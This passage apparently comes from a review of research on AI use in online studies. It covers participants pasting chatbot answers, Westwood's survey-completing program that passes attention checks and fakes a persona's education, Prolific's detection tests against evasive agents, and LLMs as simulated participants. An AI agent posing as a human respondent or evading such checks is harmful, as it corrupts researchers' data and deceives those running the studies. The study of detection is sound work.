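|---|---|---|
| Prolific, 5-minute survey | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, 10-minute survey | 50 | 2% |
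| Prolific, asked not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk, 5-minute survey | 49 | 83.7% |

Chance could easily explain the differences between the Prolific groups (4 of 50 people versus none gives a p-value of about 0.12). The gap between Prolific and Mechanical Turk is much too large to be explained by chance. However, 40.8% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

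Suspected AI users answered a comprehension question correctly less often than other participants (67.4% vs. 90.9%). This is surprising because the chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried all got it right. The researchers suggest that these participants used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. But 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, and 145 of the 153 other participants came from Prolific, so the comparison may mostly reflect differences between the two platforms.

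The suspected AI answers to one open-ended question had a median of 31 words and four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for the other answers. Researchers who ask participants to describe how a model works and give credit for each correct point could mistake suspected AI answers like these for unusually good understanding.

Xu and Malkin also blocked copying and pasting for another 51 Mechanical Turk workers. They estimated that at least 27.5% may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question. Preventing AI use therefore doesn't ensure that participants answer carefully.

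A much higher figure for Prolific comes from Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*. In their pilot study, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. This is an upper bound on AI use there, because people also copy and paste for other reasons. For the main study, the researchers added several checks:

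- 0.2% of participants failed to get past a test designed to block bots
- 2.7% received a suspicious score from software that rates how human a visitor's behaviour looks
- 1.6% followed an instruction that was invisible to people
- 4.7% tried to copy or paste, which the researchers had blocked

Only 2 of the 16 people who made up the 1.6% also had a suspicious score, so these two checks mostly flagged different participants. Several people who passed every check gave identical nonsensical answers. The true share of AI use could therefore be higher than any of these figures, although each check may also have flagged some people who did nothing wrong. Rilla and colleagues offer the case as an illustration, not an estimate of how common the problem is.

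### Programs that complete a whole study

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that answers online surveys as an invented person with a particular age, education and income. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials, which were part of a set of nearly 44,000 evaluations covering all kinds of questions.

The program also adjusted its answers to fit the invented person's education. It named 95.5% of American state capitals correctly when that person had a postgraduate degree, and 30% when the person had not finished high school. A study comparing experts with novices could therefore find a difference that a language model made up. The program could also infer what a researcher expected to find and answer accordingly. Explanation studies are especially vulnerable to this, because it's easy to guess that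 the researchers expect the explanation to help.

These results show what a program can do in surveys set up by the person who built it, but not how many such programs take part in real studies. Westwood acknowledges that nobody has a precise measure of that number.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that the threat is overstated. Completing a survey from a link is much easier than opening an account on a platform such as Prolific, building up a believable history and taking many studies without attracting attention. They also object that Westwood withheld the program's code, so others can't check the results. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply in May 2026. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific, and another used to advise the company.

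Their distinction is important, but a person with a genuine account can still hand a study over to a program. To test whether it could detect such programs, Prolific ran five of them through a survey 25 times each, including one of its own designed to avoid detection. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) compared several ways of telling these programs from people.

| Check | Automated completions caught | People correctly passed |
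|---|---|---|
| Prolific's own checker | 100% | 100% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 96% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 71% |
| Ordinary attention checks | 32% | 86% |

Prolific's checker caught all 125 automated completions and wrongly flagged none of 124 people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). Prolific funded the research, and two of its authors, including Gordon, work for the company. A third used to advise Prolific, and the others are academics who said the company had not paid them for their contributions. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the outcome and has not given outside researchers access to the checker, so they can't verify its accuracy.

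The test is convincing for the five programs, but five is a small sample. Even if they were chosen at random from all such programs, a checker that misses 45% of all such programs would catch all five about one time in 20. The people in the test also had the highest approval ratings on Prolific, so they may have been easier to recognise as human than most participants.

The checker wrongly flagged none of the 124 people, but that result is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 2.4%. An error rate that high would matter when automated respondents are rare. If 10 of 1,000 respondents were automated and the checker caught all 10 but also wrongly flagged 2.4% of the people, about 24 of the 34 flagged respondents would be human.

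In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), Gordon and colleagues then used the checker on 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It flagged between 11% and 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged respondents gave inconsistent answers and showed poor comprehension, whereas AI chatbots that the researchers tested on the survey did better than people on nearly every measure. The researchers concluded that they had mostly caught older, simpler bots. This is plausible, but the results would look the same if the checker had missed more capable bots.

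Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) got higher figures in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed their AI-detection tests, depending on the platform, with Prolific the lowest. People the team had verified in person failed 2.4% of the time. If the tests caught every program and people online failed at the same rate, about 3.7% of the Prolific participants would have been automated. The two teams used different tests, and a person who copies a chatbot's answers might fail one and pass the other. Both teams found a much larger problem on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific.

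One team had earlier cited unusual patterns in response times as evidence of bots on Prolific, but conceded in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026) that these patterns were not enough to show that bots were present.

### Are careless people a larger problem?

Several researchers think poor answers from humans are a bigger problem than automated respondents. Gordon and colleagues found that differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform were several times larger than the effects of automated respondents or AI help. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (2026), the psychologist Justin Sulik estimates that 5% to 10% of online data are junk, depending on the platform. Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, describes research from 2018 to 2023 on Mechanical Turk accounts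 that looked automated. Litman's team invited the account holders to video interviews and found that they were people, many of whom spoke little English.

Gordon and Litman work for companies that sell access to participants, so they have an interest in reassuring researchers. But Westwood agrees that rushing through surveys for the money is probably still the most common form of fraud.

They are probably right about how common each problem is, at least when they collected their data. But because AI answers can create a false effect, a small share of AI users can distort results more than a larger share of careless people. Those rates could also change quickly, because browsers that can fill in a form for their user are now available. Gordon told Retraction Watch that even predicting a couple of months ahead had become difficult.

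### A cognitive model of people reading explanations

Researchers can use simulated participants to decide which explanations to test on people. Bin Rawshan and colleagues built such a simulation, called CoAX, from the strategies that students described while thinking aloud.

CoAX stores practice cases in a simulated memory. When a new case appears, each remembered case gets a weight of

e^(−αd) / √t

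where d is how much the two cases differ, α is the simulated person's sensitivity to differences, and t is the time since they saw the remembered case. Cases that have faded too much drop out. The probability of choosing a label is its share of the total weight. For example, an identical wine labelled "high quality" four time steps ago has a weight of 0.5. If the only other remembered wine was labelled "low quality" and has a weight of 0.25, the simulated person answers "high quality" with a probability of 67%.

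In one strategy, the simulated person compares the same few attributes every time, and in another, only the attributes with the highest scores in each case. People who see signed scores can add them up instead.

The researchers fitted CoAX to the answers of the 335 people in their online experiment. For people who saw signed scores, CoAX gave the labels they chose a geometric mean probability of about 73%, compared with 65% for the best of three ordinary machine-learning models. The average accuracy of simulated groups correlated with that of the real groups at 0.988.

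This fit doesn't show that CoAX can predict what new participants will do, because the simulated groups used strategies and settings estimated from the same people. CoAX also has more adjustable settings than the other models. On a measure that penalises extra settings, where lower is better, it did slightly better for people with unsigned scores or no explanation, but worse for people with signed scores (25.7 against 21.3).

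The researchers then ran virtual experiments with 100 simulated people per condition. As the number of attributes increased towards nine, accuracy fell for simulated people given no explanations but rose for those given signed scores. This prediction depends on people using the same strategies with nine attributes as with five. Real people might give up, or invent a strategy that none of the 20 students had mentioned. Bin Rawshan and colleagues say that CoAX is for forming hypotheses and that firm conclusions still require studies with real people.

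### Language models in place of participants

Other researchers ask a language model to answer as a participant would. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) used seven models to repeat a study of two kinds of explanation. The best models matched 6 of its 9 statistical results, and did better on predictions than on how confident people felt. This is weak evidence, because coin tosses would match six or more about a quarter of the time if each result had only two possible outcomes. *ConSim* (2025) cited the paper as support for using language models as stand-in users, but added that these models do not replace studies with real people.

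In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) ran a much larger test, with 14 models and adaptations of five human studies. They mainly asked whether the models ranked explanations in the same order as people did, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

| Outcome in the human study | Conditions compared | Average across models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
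| Learning to make predictions | 3 | 0.71 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
| Accuracy with AI advice | 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| Improving a model's accuracy | 3 | 0.57 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
| Wanting to see a recommended film | 6 | 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.90 |
| Willingness to follow loan advice | – | 0.51 | 0.15 to 0.76 |

The overall average correlation was 0.65, which makes the agreement look stronger than it was. Three conditions have only six possible orders, and half of them correlate positively with the correct one. A correlation of 0.5 means that the model swapped two neighbouring conditions, which can change the conclusion. In the study of AI advice, people did best with similar examples, next best with no AI, and worst with feature scores. Nine of the 14 models scored 0.5, so each of them ranked either no AI above similar examples or feature scores above no AI.

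The figures for loan advice show how strongly each model's willingness to follow the advice depended on how large a change the advice required, rather than comparing the models with people directly. This relationship was only moderate among people in the original study, so a model with a higher figure isn't necessarily more like them.

The study of AI advice had a second task, based on written biographies. The models were so accurate without help that explanations had little room to improve their accuracy, and Kenny and colleagues left this task out of their main results. If participants secretly used a chatbot on such a task, their accuracy could also be too high for a real explanation effect to show.

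Kenny and colleagues show mathematically when a language model will rank explanations in the same order as people's average scores do. The model can be wrong about every average, as long as its errors for two explanations differ by less than the true gap between them. In the learning study, people scored 63.6% with one kind of explanation and 61.4% with another. A model that overestimates these scores by 10 and 11 points still gets the order right (73.6% and 72.4%), but one that overestimates them by 10 and 13 points reverses it (73.6% and 74.4%). Language models are therefore most useful for finding large differences, but many explanation effects are small.

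A ranking also puts one option first when there is no real difference. The fraud analysts did about as well with randomly chosen features as with real explanations, but a simulation would still have ranked one above the other. Running the model thousands of times makes the simulated ranking more precise but adds no information about people. Kenny and colleagues' confidence intervals are also calculated as if the human ranking were exact, although it comes from a limited sample.

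When language models' answers agree with the results of past human studies, researchers have good reason to use the models to choose among early designs or find confusing instructions. This agreement isn't enough to conclude that people understand an explanation, or to estimate how much it helps them. It also doesn't show that a model can stand in for both experts and novices, because repeated answers from one model vary for different reasons than answers from different people.

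People's responses to new kinds of explanation are even harder to simulate. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that models cannot simulate people in situations too far from their training data, and researchers usually want to test explanations that nobody has studied before. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) found that GPT-4o did not accurately reproduce the behaviour of 30 people even on a fairly ordinary task.

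Past studies may have been in a model's training data, so a better test of whether it can predict study results would use studies that haven't been run yet. Researchers could publish the model's predictions first, then run the experiments with people. About 20 independent comparisons between two explanations would give them an 80% chance of distinguishing a model that picks the better explanation 80% of the time from a model that guesses.
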